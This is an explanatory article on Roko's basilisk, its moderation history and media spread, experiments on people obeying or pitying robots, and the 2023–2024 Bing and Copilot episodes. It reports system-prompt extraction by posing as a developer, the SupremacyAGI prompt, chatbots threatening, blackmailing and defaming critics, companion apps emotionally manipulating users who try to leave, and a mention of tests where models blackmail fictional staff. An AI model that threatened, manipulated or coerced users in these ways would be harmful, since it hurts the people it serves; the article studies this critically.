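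Some people suspect Yudkowsky made up this explanation later to save face. One commenter under Bensinger's article argued that the 2010 reply shows a man who was genuinely scared. But his being scared is compatible with his later explanation. In 2010 he wrote that Roko had potentially given superintelligences more of a motive to do "extremely evil things", which someone worried about an unknown variant of the argument could also have written. Critics are right that he took the danger seriously, but this doesn't mean he accepted Roko's argument.

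His claim that there was no benefit is harder to defend. Roko was warning people about a proposed AI design, and if it had such a terrible flaw, its supporters needed to know. Bensinger replied that people should first discuss a risk like this in private. He added that Roko could have objected to the design in one sentence, without mentioning blackmail, by saying that a utilitarian AI would commit atrocities for the greater good. But as the same commenter observed, no private channel reached everyone who might one day build such an AI.

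The dispute is confusing because it involves two different dangers. One is that thinking about the AI could lead it to torture someone, which could happen only if some version of the argument is correct. The other is that the argument could frighten people and make them miserable, even if it is wrong.

These dangers call for opposite policies. If the threat might be real, it makes sense to keep quiet even about the argument's flaws, because someone could find a way to repair them. Yudkowsky gave this reason for withholding some of his objections. If the only danger is distress, a moderator should make the flaws easy to find and avoid suggesting that there is something to fear. Yudkowsky had both dangers in mind when he banned the subject, but the only evidence of harm is of distress.

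### From Slate to Grimes

In July 2014 the magazine Slate published an article by David Auerbach called "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". Auerbach wrote that the basilisk threatened only people who accepted its premises, but that at least some members of LessWrong accepted them. Bensinger objected that Auerbach never established how many. According to the LessWrong wiki, the only evidence offered by people who have repeated the claim is the forum's moderation.

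Later that year, the popular webcomic xkcd mentioned the basilisk in a caption. In *Todays xkcd*, a LessWrong discussion, users debated what to do about the visitors they expected. One proposed selling plush basilisks to raise money, reasoning that people would stop mocking the forum if its members could laugh at themselves. Yudkowsky wrote a long attack on RationalWiki in Reddit's xkcd forum, whose moderators temporarily removed it because the comic hadn't mentioned RationalWiki. He also confirmed that he had banned people from a LessWrong Facebook group for making stupid comments, including some who were mocking the basilisk. Several users told him this would only make things worse.

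By then the idea no longer depended on LessWrong to spread. The singer Grimes put a character called Rococo Basilisk in a 2015 music video, and Elon Musk contacted her in 2018 after thinking of the same pun. They became a couple, which gave journalists a new reason to explain the thought experiment, as The Conversation did in *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together*. According to the press release for a later Grimes song, listening to it would make future AI overlords "less likely to delete your offspring". This was a joke about placating AI, and few listeners can have taken it seriously.

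The retellings also simplified the argument. In the television comedy *Silicon Valley*, the programmer Gilfoyle decides to work on an AI because he expects all-powerful machines to punish anyone who didn't help them. He doesn't mention simulated copies or Newcomb's problem. His version is easier to remember than Roko's and sounds more plausible, because people already know about tyrants who punish the disloyal.

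*Roko's basilisk*, an article on the science website IFLScience, mistakenly attributes the sentence about nightmares to Yudkowsky, who was quoting Roko. This makes it look as if the founder of the forum had reported the panic himself.

*Explaining Roko's Basilisk* (2020) describes the idea as basically a meme for mocking LessWrong or technology enthusiasts. People can also use it to discredit unrelated opinions. *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* presents the basilisk as an unhinged belief from the website of Yudkowsky, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares. But the book's title predicts that a superintelligence would kill everyone, so nobody would have a reason to placate it.

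### How many people were frightened

Much of the evidence of panic is second-hand. Roko reported one anonymous person's nightmares, and Yudkowsky mentioned damaged readers in his deletion notice but did not say how many there were or what had happened to them. A commenter under Bensinger's article remembered one man who was "hideously upset" and described him as prone to anxiety and obsession. He may well be the person Roko described, in which case several of the reports concern the same man.

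RationalWiki's editors say they wrote a separate article on the basilisk because distressed LessWrong readers emailed them for help. The editors were in a position to know, but they gave no numbers and were critics of the forum. According to the article, some users tried to work out how to erase the traces of their lives so that a future AI couldn't reconstruct them.

Gwern, a well-known LessWrong user, reported that only a few people on the site seemed to take the basilisk very seriously. Gwern found it funny that outsiders who didn't know any affected people were so confident about who they were. Later accounts have generally treated the stories of mass panic as exaggerated.

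The only numbers come from a 2016 survey of LessWrong's current and former users, which asked whether they had ever felt "any sort of anxiety" about the basilisk. RationalWiki gives the results:

| Answer | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| Never felt anxious about it | 79.4% | 1,275 |
| Felt anxious, but as someone who worries about everything | 11.8% | 189 |
| Felt anxious about it | 8.8% | 142 |

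About a fifth of those who answered had felt some anxiety. But someone who felt uneasy for only a moment could answer "yes", and nearly half of the survey's 3,083 respondents skipped this question. Respondents also chose to take a long survey about LessWrong, so they don't represent everyone who has heard of the basilisk. The survey shows that the fear wasn't confined to one or two people, but it can't show how many suffered badly.

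The fear has also outlasted the ban. *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, a post by someone familiar with the forum's moderation, estimates that about one new user a month arrives worried about the basilisk or something like it. The writer also knows roughly a hundred people who take acausal trade seriously and are calm about it.

First-hand accounts, such as Roko's own regret, are rarer and more informative. A more recent user, who wrote from a new account to avoid ridicule, couldn't sleep some nights because of dread of the basilisk. Another had been frightened by similar ideas in 2013 and mostly recovered, but still hadn't signed up to have their body frozen after death, although many of their friends had.

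The most detailed account comes from Horosphere, the pseudonymous user who wrote the 2026 defence of the basilisk discussed in the previous section. Horosphere at first dismissed the idea, with some unease, because an AI can't change the past. The threat began to make sense after Horosphere learned about functional decision theory. When asked whether anyone was trying to appease the basilisk, Horosphere said yes and suggested that the post itself could count as an attempt. Horosphere also wouldn't work on making AI safe, even if able to contribute, "because of the basilisk".

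The evidence suggests that a small number of people were seriously distressed and many more felt a little uneasy, but it doesn't support the claim that the whole community was terrified.

### Why counterarguments may not help

*Worrying less about acausal extortion* describes what used to happen when a worried newcomer posted on LessWrong. Other users explained why the threat doesn't work, and the newcomer then asked about a special case they hadn't covered. The author came to think no explanation would ever be enough, because these people were caught in a loop of anxiety that further discussion prolonged.

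Clinicians see a similar pattern in scrupulosity, a form of obsessive-compulsive disorder in which people are tormented by the fear of sin or divine punishment. A scrupulous Catholic might go to confession and feel better, then wonder whether the confession was complete and go back. Because reassurance brings relief, the person learns to seek it again whenever a doubt appears, and doubts keep appearing because nobody can provide complete certainty. Therapists therefore often help patients face the frightening thought without seeking reassurance, so they learn to tolerate uncertainty.

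Applying this to the basilisk is an inference. RationalWiki suggests that therapists who have dealt with scrupulosity could help its worried readers, but its article is not a clinical source, and no one can diagnose a stranger from forum posts. Many people who ask about the basilisk are probably just curious, and a good argument may be all they need.

The inference is plausible because the basilisk suits this kind of doubt unusually well. Readers can imagine the punishment to be as bad as they like, so even a tiny remaining probability seems like a strong reason to keep worrying. When someone told Horosphere that this amounts to demanding proof that the threat is impossible, Horosphere answered that a very powerful counterargument would be enough, but that nobody had provided one in several months of discussion. The fear also discourages people from examining the idea. Horosphere avoided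 working through the argument in detail for fear of becoming "more deeply entangled".

*Worrying less about acausal extortion* recommends sleep, exercise and other interests, and a therapist or psychiatrist if the fear persists. It also suggests asking a friend to take the problem seriously for one or two conversations, which limits the reassurance. The author admits they have never seen anyone go from very worried to not worried, so the advice is sensible but untested.

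### The basilisk as implicit religion

In *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (2018), the anthropologist Beth Singler reads the basilisk as an example of implicit religion. The term describes commitments that take a religious form even though the people who hold them may not think of them as religious.

Like a God who judges the dead, Roko's AI knows what everyone did and recreates the dead to punish them. It condemns people who have heard about it and spares those who haven't, which resembles an old theological puzzle about whether missionaries endanger the people they preach to. Roko's lottery ticket, a small payment that cancels an enormous debt, somewhat resembles the indulgences sold by the medieval Church. RationalWiki says much of its article will make more sense if readers replace "artificial intelligence" with "God" and "acausal trade" with "prayer".

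Singler's reading helps explain why people who don't believe in hell can be frightened by something so similar. They may have rejected the doctrine but still find it natural to imagine a judge who sees everything. The reading doesn't show that the argument is wrong, since an idea can resemble a religious one and still be true. It fits a few frightened individuals better than it fits LessWrong as a whole, because Roko wanted to prevent the AI he described from being built, and most other users didn't believe in it.

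Catholic writers have long advised scrupulous people to choose one confessor and trust his judgement. People who fear the basilisk have no equivalent authority. Yudkowsky came closest, but he had declared the subject too dangerous to discuss.

### The Zizians

The most serious claims about the basilisk's influence concern the Zizians, a small group around a blogger called Ziz LaSota. Investigators have linked people associated with the group to several killings in the United States between 2022 and 2025.

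LaSota wrote on her blog that she came to expect "a coalition of all unfriendly A.I.s" to torture her until the end of the universe if she kept trying to save the world. The New York Times quoted the passage in 2025 and reported that she was preoccupied with Roko's basilisk. Roko's AI punishes people who do too little to save the world, but LaSota expected to be punished for trying, so placating the AIs would have meant giving up.

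People who knew the group have said its members had a rule of never yielding to threats and of answering them with force, so that anyone who could predict this would leave them alone. This goes well beyond the advice to refuse acausal blackmail, which only requires a person to carry on as before. Retaliation deters only people who know about the rule, so violence against a landlord or police officer who has never heard of it achieves nothing, even by the rule's own logic.

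In August 2025, federal prosecutors in Vermont announced that they would seek the death penalty for one person associated with the group, whom they accused of murdering a Border Patrol agent that January. Prosecutors in California had charged another with murdering a landlord who was expected to testify against others associated with the group. LaSota faced firearms charges in Maryland but no charges over the killings. No court had yet ruled on these allegations, and the cases may have progressed since then.

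LaSota's blog is good evidence that the basilisk frightened her, but it doesn't connect that fear to any of the deaths. Anna Salamon, who directs the Center for Applied Rationality, an organisation close to LessWrong, gave the New York Times a broader explanation. She thought that believing AI will either create a utopia or kill everyone already gets people partway to the dynamics of a doomsday cult. Fear of the basilisk alone explains very little, since 331 people reported some anxiety about it in the 2016 survey and only a handful of people are involved in the killings.

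## Experiments with machines that plead, command or threaten

Researchers can't test how people would respond to a vengeful superintelligence, but since the 2000s they have studied responses to small robots that beg or give orders, and more recently to chatbots that protest when someone tries to leave. People give way to these machines surprisingly often, but it is harder to tell why. Someone who leaves a begging robot switched on might be afraid of it, but they might also feel sorry for it or want to hear what it says next.

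### Robots that beg to stay on

In *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* (2007), Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues had people play the code-breaking game Mastermind with the iCat, a 38-centimetre robot cat with a movable face. The robot was on the player's side and suggested colours. Some players got clever suggestions and others got poor ones. The robot also either asked politely to make a suggestion or insisted that it was its turn.

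According to the instructions, the player would have to switch the robot off after the game, which would erase its memory and personality forever. After eight minutes the experimenter gave the order by walkie-talkie, and the robot began to beg. The switch was a dial. As the player turned it, the robot's speech slowed, like that of the computer HAL in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Turning it back sped the speech up again.

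A software error and procedural mistakes spoiled 11 of the 49 participants' sessions. The remaining 38 participants all switched the robot off. Those who had played with the clever, polite version took 34.5 seconds on average, compared with 11.8 seconds for those who had played with the unhelpful, pushy one. In a KAZU radio report (2013), one woman tells the robot that she will switch it off and then doesn't. Bartneck recalls others apologising to the robot and explaining that they had to switch it off.

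The 34.5-second figure is easy to overinterpret. The clock started when the experimenter gave the order, so the figure includes time people spent listening to the robot. The group had only eight members, and their times varied widely. The robot begged everyone, so the study can't isolate the effect of begging. Nobody asked the participants for their reasons.

Still, people don't seem to have acted out of fear. A frightened person should be most careful with a clever, unfriendly robot, yet people switched that version off after 15.3 seconds, less than half the time they took with the clever, polite one. The experimenters had also told them that the robot would remember nothing, so they had little reason to expect it to retaliate later.

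Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) tested the effect of a plea by itself in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?* Their 85 participants, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot, planning a week of activities and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. An experimenter in another room chose the robot's lines from a script. The robot joked and talked about itself with some participants and kept to the task with the others.

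A voice on the loudspeaker then told participants that they could switch the robot off if they liked. The robot cried "Please do not switch me off!" to 43 of them and said it was scared it would stay dark. It said nothing to the other 42.

Thirteen of the 43 people whose robot pleaded (30%) left it on, compared with one of the 42 whose robot did not (2%). Those who did switch it off waited 10.0 seconds on average after a plea and 4.7 seconds when there was none. After a plea, people whose robot had been businesslike until then waited an average of 14.4 seconds, whereas people whose robot had been chatty waited 6.2. Horstmann and colleagues think that the emotional outburst contradicted people's impression of the businesslike robot, and that people needed time to make sense of it.

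The 14 people who left the robot on explained why in writing, and some gave several reasons. Eight felt sorry for it and six didn't want to act against its will. Three said the choice was theirs. Two wondered whether it would keep interacting with them, and one was surprised by what it did. Only two mentioned any fear of their own, and both were afraid of doing something wrong. One of them, a 23-year-old woman, wasn't sure how to operate the robot.

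Participants also rated their agreement with statements such as "Something bad might happen if robots developed into living beings". Those with the most negative attitudes toward robots took about the same time to switch the robot off whether or not it pleaded. If people had hesitated out of fear of the robot, the plea should have delayed this group the most. The questionnaire measures general unease and has no items about revenge, so the result isn't decisive, but pity or fascination explains it more easily than fear does.

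Everyone switched off Bartneck's robot, but nearly a third of people left the pleading Nao on. The experiments differed in the robots and what they said, but also in the instructions. Bartneck and colleagues told people beforehand that they would have to switch the robot off, whereas Horstmann and colleagues gave them a choice.

Other experiments also suggest that people who pity a robot will usually still harm it if an experimenter tells them to. In the 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram had an experimenter tell people to give electric shocks to a "student", an actor who pretended to be in pain. Horstmann and colleagues describe a version in which Bartneck and others made a robot the student. Every participant went up to the maximum voltage, although many were uncomfortable and felt compassion for the robot. In the matching experiment with a human student, 40% did. In another study everyone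 obeyed an instruction to destroy a small robot with a hammer, and most giggled or laughed as they did it.

### Robots that give orders

In *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?*, Cormier, Newman and colleagues (2013) at the University of Manitoba tested whether people, who readily obey human experimenters, would also obey a robot. They chose a task that people would not want to continue, renaming computer files from .jpg to .png for 80 minutes. They told participants that the work would provide data for a machine-learning system, and told them three times that they could stop whenever they liked.

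Half of the participants worked under a 27-year-old actor in a lab coat. The other half worked under a Nao robot with a childlike voice. The researchers said the robot had advanced artificial intelligence, but a person in the next room controlled it.

When someone tried to stop, the supervisor asked them to continue because the study needed more data. If they insisted on stopping, the supervisor became firmer, ending with "The experiment requires that you continue." The researchers modelled this procedure on Milgram's.

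The human kept 86% of participants working for the full 80 minutes, and the robot kept 46%. In the World Economic Forum's *Can robots be managers, too?* (2014), two of the researchers, James Young and Derek Cormier, write that they had expected people to more or less ignore the robot. Instead, people argued with it, proposed compromises and tried to change its mind. Some said afterwards that they had thought the robot might be broken, but they had kept renaming files.

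The robot's authority probably came from the university. The participants had agreed to help with a study and thought the researchers needed the data, so stopping early meant letting somebody down. IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss* quotes a similar suggestion from the original paper, that people may transfer the role of authority from the robot to a person.

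According to Vice's *a robot made me do it*, several participants seemed nervous or guilty when the robot said it was notifying the lead researcher. This is the closest thing to fear of punishment in the study, and they were nervous about a human finding out.

In *Please Continue, We Need More Data*, Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues (2016) ran a series of similar experiments with a human, a remote-controlled robot and robots with different bodies. About half the participants kept working for a robot after saying they wanted to stop. The researchers found no effect on obedience from the robot's body or from how autonomous people thought it was. They suggest that obedience may depend more on how much authority people think the robot has.

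If people were afraid of displeasing the robot itself, they should be less afraid when they learn that a person controls it. These experiments didn't find that this knowledge made a difference, but they also didn't show that it makes none.

All of these robots are now old technology, and they followed scripts or had hidden operators because no robot of the time could hold such a conversation unaided. Psychologists at a Polish university have continued the work on obedience. In *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm* (2023), Grzyb, Maj and Doliński gave a robot the experimenter's role in Milgram's procedure. In 2025, according to SWPS University, three of its researchers and a colleague published a comparison of human and robot supervisors in a tedious task. In both studies the robot still acts for an institution, so obeying the robot is hard to separate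 from obeying the people who put it in charge.

### Chatbots that protest at a goodbye

The nearest modern counterpart to the begging robot is the companion app, a chatbot that companies market as a friend or romantic partner. Many of these companies earn money from advertising and subscriptions, so they benefit when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined what the apps do when a user tries to leave.

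Users don't need to say goodbye before closing the apps, but some do, and this gives the apps a chance to respond before they leave. In three collections of real conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% included a farewell, and longer conversations were more likely to include one.

The researchers next tested six popular apps. A language model played the user, chatted briefly and then said goodbye, 200 times on each app. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used emotional tactics to try to keep the user there. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness service called Flourish, never did this.

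Some replies complained that the user was leaving too soon, and others suggested that leaving would hurt the chatbot. About 50 of the 1,000 replies from the five apps used the language of physical restraint, as if the user needed permission to go. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the companies intended these replies or the models learned to produce them.

To test whether such replies work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults talk for 15 minutes with Jessie, a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4. Each participant then sent a farewell and received one of six replies, chosen at random. Participants could press a button to end the conversation or stay for up to ten more minutes. The last column of the table comes from a closer reading of 250 conversations in which people wrote at least one more message after a manipulative reply.

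| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed | Average messages sent | Negative reactions among those who kept writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a peaceful day | 16 seconds | 0.2 | not assessed |
| Has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 4.1% |
| Grabs the user's arm and forbids them to go | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 32.6% |
| Demands an answer before the user leaves | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 10.9% |
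| Complains that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 6.4% |
| Claims to exist only for the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 20.8% |

All five manipulative replies kept people in the conversation longer than the neutral one. The most effective was a promise of one more thing to say, which relies on the fear of missing out. In every conversation the researchers read from that group, the person responded with curiosity, often by asking what the thing was.

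The wording explains part of this result. When a chatbot's message announces that there is more to say, the listener has to reply to hear the rest, whereas "Goodbye and take care" ends the conversation. The effect is real, but it may come as much from the ordinary rules of conversation as from any special power of chatbots.

A repeat with a representative US sample of 1,160 people found the same effect after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. People who received the hint were more curious than those who received a neutral farewell, but they didn't expect to enjoy continuing the conversation any more than the others did.

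Politeness also mattered. Of the people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, 42.8% answered courteously and 75.4% repeated that they were leaving. Human goodbyes often take several turns, and many participants seem to have said goodbye to the chatbot in the same way. Even among those whose chatbot had "grabbed" them, 43.5% were polite, and one suggested talking again after 8 p.m.

The study can't rule out fear, because a nervous person might also answer politely and the researchers measured anger, curiosity, guilt and enjoyment but not fear. But participants had little to be afraid of, since they were using an unfamiliar app in a paid experiment and could leave by clicking a button. Someone who had confided in the same app for a year might feel differently.

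Guilt didn't explain any of the extra time or messages either. In Horstmann's experiment, by contrast, pity was the most common reason for leaving the robot on. A robot that says it is scared of the dark may arouse more pity than a chatbot that complains about a goodbye. De Freitas and colleagues also suspect that guilt needs a closer relationship than people can form in 15 minutes.

### When pressure makes people resist

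Some participants didn't give way. Of all participants who kept writing, 14.8% reacted negatively, a figure that excludes those who left. One person asked the chatbot that had grabbed their arm, "Are you threatening me?" Another, whose chatbot claimed to exist only for them, told it that it was about to stop existing and added "lol".

Psychologists call this resistance to felt pressure "reactance." According to Jack Brehm's 1966 theory, people who feel that someone is taking away their freedom want to reassert it. They may argue, get angry or do the opposite of what the other person wants. This is one reason a threat like the one from Roko's AI could backfire.

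Reactance also makes people's behaviour easy to misread. Anger helped to explain why participants sent more messages and wrote more words after all five manipulative replies, but it didn't explain why they stayed longer. De Freitas and colleagues interpret this as brief bursts of protest. A company that counted only messages would record the protests as engagement, and an observer who saw only the numbers might mistake them for attempts to placate the chatbot.

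Open pressure may also drive people away later. In a final experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange from an imaginary companion app and rated, on a 100-point scale, whether they would consider giving up the app. The average was 45.6 after a neutral goodbye, 70.0 after the claim to exist only for the user and 73.8 after the grabbed arm. After the hint about one more thing, which had kept people longest, it was 43.0, about the same as after the neutral goodbye. People who say they would leave an imaginary app might not leave a real one, but the difference between the tactics is large.

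### What a test of fear would need

None of these experiments measured whether people comply with a machine's threat. The iCat and the Nao pleaded, and the robot supervisor in Manitoba insisted. The chatbot that forbade people to leave came closest to a threat, but it couldn't physically hold them back and didn't say what would happen if they left. The experiments encouraged people to see the machine as an agent but gave them little reason to think it could hurt them.

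In an experiment by Saunderson and Nejat (2021), a robot tried to persuade people to change their answers in tests of attention and memory. Scientific American's *To Better Persuade a Human, a Robot Should Use This Trick* reports that Saunderson introduced the robot as the participants' peer in half of the tasks and as an authority that controlled financial rewards and penalties in the others. People were more likely to follow the robot when it was a peer. Reactance is one possible explanation.

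The World Economic Forum's *Having a 'mean' robot as your boss might improve your performance* (2018) reports that people did better on a cognitive test when a "mean" robot supervised them than when a "nice" one did. They may have paid more attention because they were wary of the mean robot, but concentrating harder on a test isn't the same as giving in to a demand.

Tests in which language models blackmail fictional staff don't show whether people give in to a machine's threats either, because they record what the model does and no real person has to respond.

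These results give little reason to assume that people who obey a machine or treat it gently do so out of fear. Pity, surprise, curiosity, politeness and the experimenter's authority explain most of what people did, and participants in Horstmann's study gave some of these reasons themselves. It would also be wrong to conclude that threats from machines don't work, because how people treat a robot that begs for its life is weak evidence of how they would treat an AI that could empty their bank account.

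A direct test would have to make the threat believable, which is ethically awkward. Cormier and colleagues discussed the ethics of obedience experiments at length, even though theirs only pressed people to rename files. But a mild version seems possible. A chatbot could tell participants that it will cut their $5 bonus if they give it a bad review. The researchers could vary whether participants believe that it controls the bonus and whether they believe that it will see the review. If people soften their reviews only when they believe both, they are placating the chatbot. If their reviews are just as kind when they believe neither, the threat isn't the cause.

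## Bing's chatbot in 2023 and the users who feared it

In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot, built on technology from OpenAI, to its search engine Bing and opened it to a limited group of testers. The chatbot threatened some users, and testers soon posted screenshots in which it argued about what year it was, insulted them and demanded apologies. It often called itself Sydney, a codename that Microsoft had told it to keep secret.

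### The threats

Microsoft steered the chatbot partly with written instructions included in its input. Kevin Liu, a student at Stanford, got the chatbot to reveal them. Marvin von Hagen, a 23-year-old student in Munich, then did the same by claiming to be a developer at OpenAI, and published the result on Twitter.

Five days later, von Hagen asked the chatbot what it knew about him, what it honestly thought of him, and whether protecting its rules was more important than not harming him. Simon Willison's *Bing* (2023) reproduces the exchange. The screen first showed searches for von Hagen's name and "Bing Chat". The chatbot then named his university, gave his Twitter follower count (503) and mentioned his tweet about its instructions. It called him a potential threat and wrote, "My rules are more important than not harming you". It said it would report him to the authorities if he tried to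 hack it again, and ended the message with a smiley.

The most famous line in the reply is "I will not harm you unless you harm me first", but the lines after it are much tamer. The chatbot added a second exception, for people who request harmful content, and listed what it would do "in that case". It might add a disclaimer, summarise search results harmlessly or do a similar but harmless task. The model seems to have assembled much of its threat from text it had already been given. The options come almost word for word from the leaked instructions, and von Hagen had posed the choice between its rules and harming him in his own question.

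Von Hagen evidently asked more than once, because the published versions differ. In Time's *Bing's AI Is Threatening Users* (2023), the chatbot calls him "talented, curious and adventurous", then says it doesn't want him to harm it. *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*, a collection of such exchanges on LessWrong, warns that some of the screenshots could be fake. But the screenshots share a repetitive style that would be hard to imitate, and several journalists got similar replies themselves.

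### How it found its critics

According to the leaked instructions, the model's own knowledge ended in 2021, so that knowledge couldn't have included a tweet from 2023. The chatbot relied on web search for newer information. When a user asked a question, it could produce up to three search queries, and the software then added text from the results to the model's input. If the results included a complaint about the chatbot, the model wrote its reply from input that contained that complaint.

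The chatbot came across its critics only when someone typed a name, asked a question that led to a search or pasted in a link. That person didn't have to be the critic. A writer for Tom's Hardware asked the chatbot who had harmed it, and it named Liu and von Hagen. When the writer asked what it would like to do to Liu, it began a reply about making him regret it, which the app erased before the writer could record the exact words. When the writer asked again, it said that it wasn't allowed to harm anyone but that both students should apologise.

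The chatbot was also hostile to journalists who had written about it. A Reddit user reported that it became very hostile when asked to read an Ars Technica article about Liu's trick. Harrison Dupré reports in *Bing AI Flies Into Unhinged Rage at Journalist* that after Benj Edwards of Ars Technica wrote about this, the chatbot called him "the culprit and the enemy". The chatbot told Tom's Hardware that it would like to sue several publications.

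Matt O'Brien, a reporter for the Associated Press, asked Bing's chatbot to explain its complaints about news coverage. It threatened to expose him for spreading falsehoods, compared him to Hitler and claimed to have evidence linking him to a murder in the 1990s, according to an extract from his report quoted in TheZvi's *AI #1*. The chatbot also told Seth Lazar, a philosophy professor, that it could blackmail, hack and ruin him. The message then disappeared, but Lazar had recorded his screen.

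The chatbot didn't threaten every critic. When someone gave it a link to Willison's article, it merely claimed that Willison had made the whole thing up for entertainment.

### Kevin Roose's conversation

In the best-known conversation, on 14 February, Kevin Roose, a technology columnist for the New York Times, talked to the chatbot for two hours, and it did not threaten him. He described the conversation in *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (2023), and the newspaper published the full transcript.

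Roose asked the chatbot about its "shadow self", the psychologist Carl Jung's term for the part of their personality that people hide. It answered that it might not have one. He asked it to imagine that it did and to be "as unfiltered as possible". It agreed, asked him to remember that this was "not the real me", and wrote that it was tired of its rules and wanted to be powerful and alive. When he pressed for details, it listed destructive acts such as hacking computers and spreading propaganda.

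After about an hour, the chatbot told Roose that it loved him. He said he was happily married and tried to change the subject, but it insisted that he didn't love his wife. When he asked for help buying a rake, it gave him sensible advice and then went back to asking for his love.

McGregor (2023), in *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv*, reads the conversation as improvised theatre in which Roose's prompts led and the chatbot followed. TheZvi similarly points out that Roose won the chatbot's "trust" with easy questions whenever it became defensive, and asked it for a secret shortly before it declared its love. This reading explains the shadow self well, but it is less convincing for the second hour, when the chatbot kept restarting the love scene despite Roose's repeated attempts to end it.

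Roose understood how language models work and had rolled his eyes at a Google engineer who thought one was sentient. Even so, he had trouble sleeping afterwards. He worried that such systems might learn to persuade people to do harmful things, and might eventually do harmful things themselves. This wasn't basilisk-style fear, because he didn't expect to be punished for criticising the chatbot. He published his criticism two days later. Newer chatbots went on to produce some unflattering descriptions of him.

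### Microsoft's explanation and its limits

Microsoft responded on 15 February in *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post about the first week of testing. It said that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model about which question it was answering. It also said that the model tended to reflect the user's tone, which could lead to "a style we didn't intend". Microsoft added that this took a lot of prompting, so most users wouldn't see it.

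Long sessions may explain what happened to Roose, but they probably don't explain the threat to von Hagen. The leaked instructions told the chatbot to introduce itself only at the beginning of a conversation, and the reply containing the threat opens with "Hello, this is Bing". If the chatbot was following that instruction, it threatened him in its first message.

Outsiders could only guess at the deeper cause of the chatbot's behaviour. TheZvi quotes a hypothesis from Gwern, the LessWrong user who had doubted the stories of mass panic about Roko's basilisk. Gwern suspected that Microsoft had rushed out a version of GPT-4, OpenAI's next model, without most of the training on human ratings that had made ChatGPT polite. Random web pages in the model's input would have made it even less predictable. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* confirms that the chatbot ran on GPT-4, but the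 rest is still a guess. Karnofsky, in *What does Bing Chat tell us about AI risk?*, thought the chatbot was probably acting out a kind of story it had seen before. He was more disturbed that nobody could clearly explain what it did.

On 17 February, Microsoft announced in another post titled *The new Bing & Edge* that users could ask only five questions per session and 50 per day. The chatbot also began refusing to discuss itself, according to Willison. Microsoft soon raised the limits to six and 60.

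Many users were upset at losing Sydney. *Microsoft "lobotomized" AI-powered Bing Chat, and its fans aren't happy* (2023) quotes an Ars Technica report that readers had written in about people who believed they had found a way to help the chatbot escape its restrictions, though the model had made all of it up. These people sided with the chatbot out of attachment rather than fear.

### SupremacyAGI

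A year later, users found a short prompt that could make Microsoft's chatbot, by then called Copilot, demand worship. In it, the user said they disliked the chatbot's new name, SupremacyAGI, and the law that required them to worship it, both of which were fictitious. They therefore asked whether they could still call it Copilot, and said they would feel more comfortable "as equals and friends".

Copilot often replied as if both were real. It told one user that it was their superior and master, and invented a "Supremacy Act of 2024" to justify the claim. It threatened people who refused with torture, a brain implant or an army of drones and cyborgs, according to Windows Central's *Meet Microsoft Copilot's "evil twin," SupremacyAGI*. One reply ordered the user to declare their worship and added "say it, or else".

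The prompt politely asks the chatbot for permission not to worship it, which takes for granted that the chatbot is an all-powerful machine. It contains no threat and doesn't ask for role-play. Understanding AI explains that a model continuing a text also has to infer what kind of author or character would have written the next part. In stories, an all-powerful machine rarely answers such a request like a helpful assistant, so the prompt made a tyrant's reply more likely.

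The prompt didn't always produce that reply. One user had to try several times. The Daily Dot's *'I can unleash my army of cyborgs'* (2024) describes another conversation, in which Copilot said the user could keep using the old name as long as they respected its authority. If the prompt had uncovered a stable hidden personality with a plan to rule, it would be odd for that personality to care about its name in one conversation but not in the next.

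Microsoft called the behaviour "an exploit, not a feature" and blocked the prompt within days. It also blamed deliberately crafted prompts for other disturbing replies from that month. The data scientist Colin Fraser disputed this after Copilot answered a question about suicide encouragingly at first and then cruelly. He told Davalos and Bass, in *Chatbots keep going rogue, as Microsoft probes AI-powered Copilot* (2024), that he had done nothing "particularly sneaky or tricky".

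So a user can lead a model to play a hostile role without meaning to. Von Hagen may have done this. He asked about harm, and the search results showed the model that he had exposed its secret rules. His question and the results together described a conflict between a machine and its enemy, much as the later prompt described a tyrant and a subject. This is an inference, since nobody outside Microsoft could inspect what the model received.

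The SupremacyAGI threats were far more violent than anything the chatbot wrote to von Hagen, but they don't seem to have frightened many people into obeying. Windows Central and The Daily Dot describe users who argued with the chatbot or shared its replies, and neither mentions anyone who worshipped it out of fear. The persona was probably less frightening because users had created it themselves by pasting in a prompt.

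### What the chatbots could do to people

Almost none of the threats were ones the chatbots could carry out.

| Threat or wish | Target | What the chatbot could do |
|---|---|---|
| Report him to the authorities | Von Hagen | Nothing, since it couldn't contact anyone outside the chat |
| Blackmail, hack and ruin him | Lazar | Nothing beyond writing messages about it |
| Expose him for spreading falsehoods | O'Brien | Make false claims to other users who asked about him |
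| Sue journalists | Roose and others | List the steps in a lawsuit |
| Send drones and cyborgs | Copilot users in 2024 | Nothing, since it had none |

According to one of the leaked instructions, Sydney's "action is limited to the chat box". The chatbot had already broken the instruction about its codename, so this one alone would be poor protection, but the software also limited what it could do. Ronacher, another programmer who wrote about the exchange with von Hagen, noted that the chatbot's web access only retrieved information. Microsoft's first blog post listed sending email and booking flights among the features that testers had asked for, so the chatbot evidently couldn't do either. Roose told his readers that it could talk about destructive acts but not carry them out.

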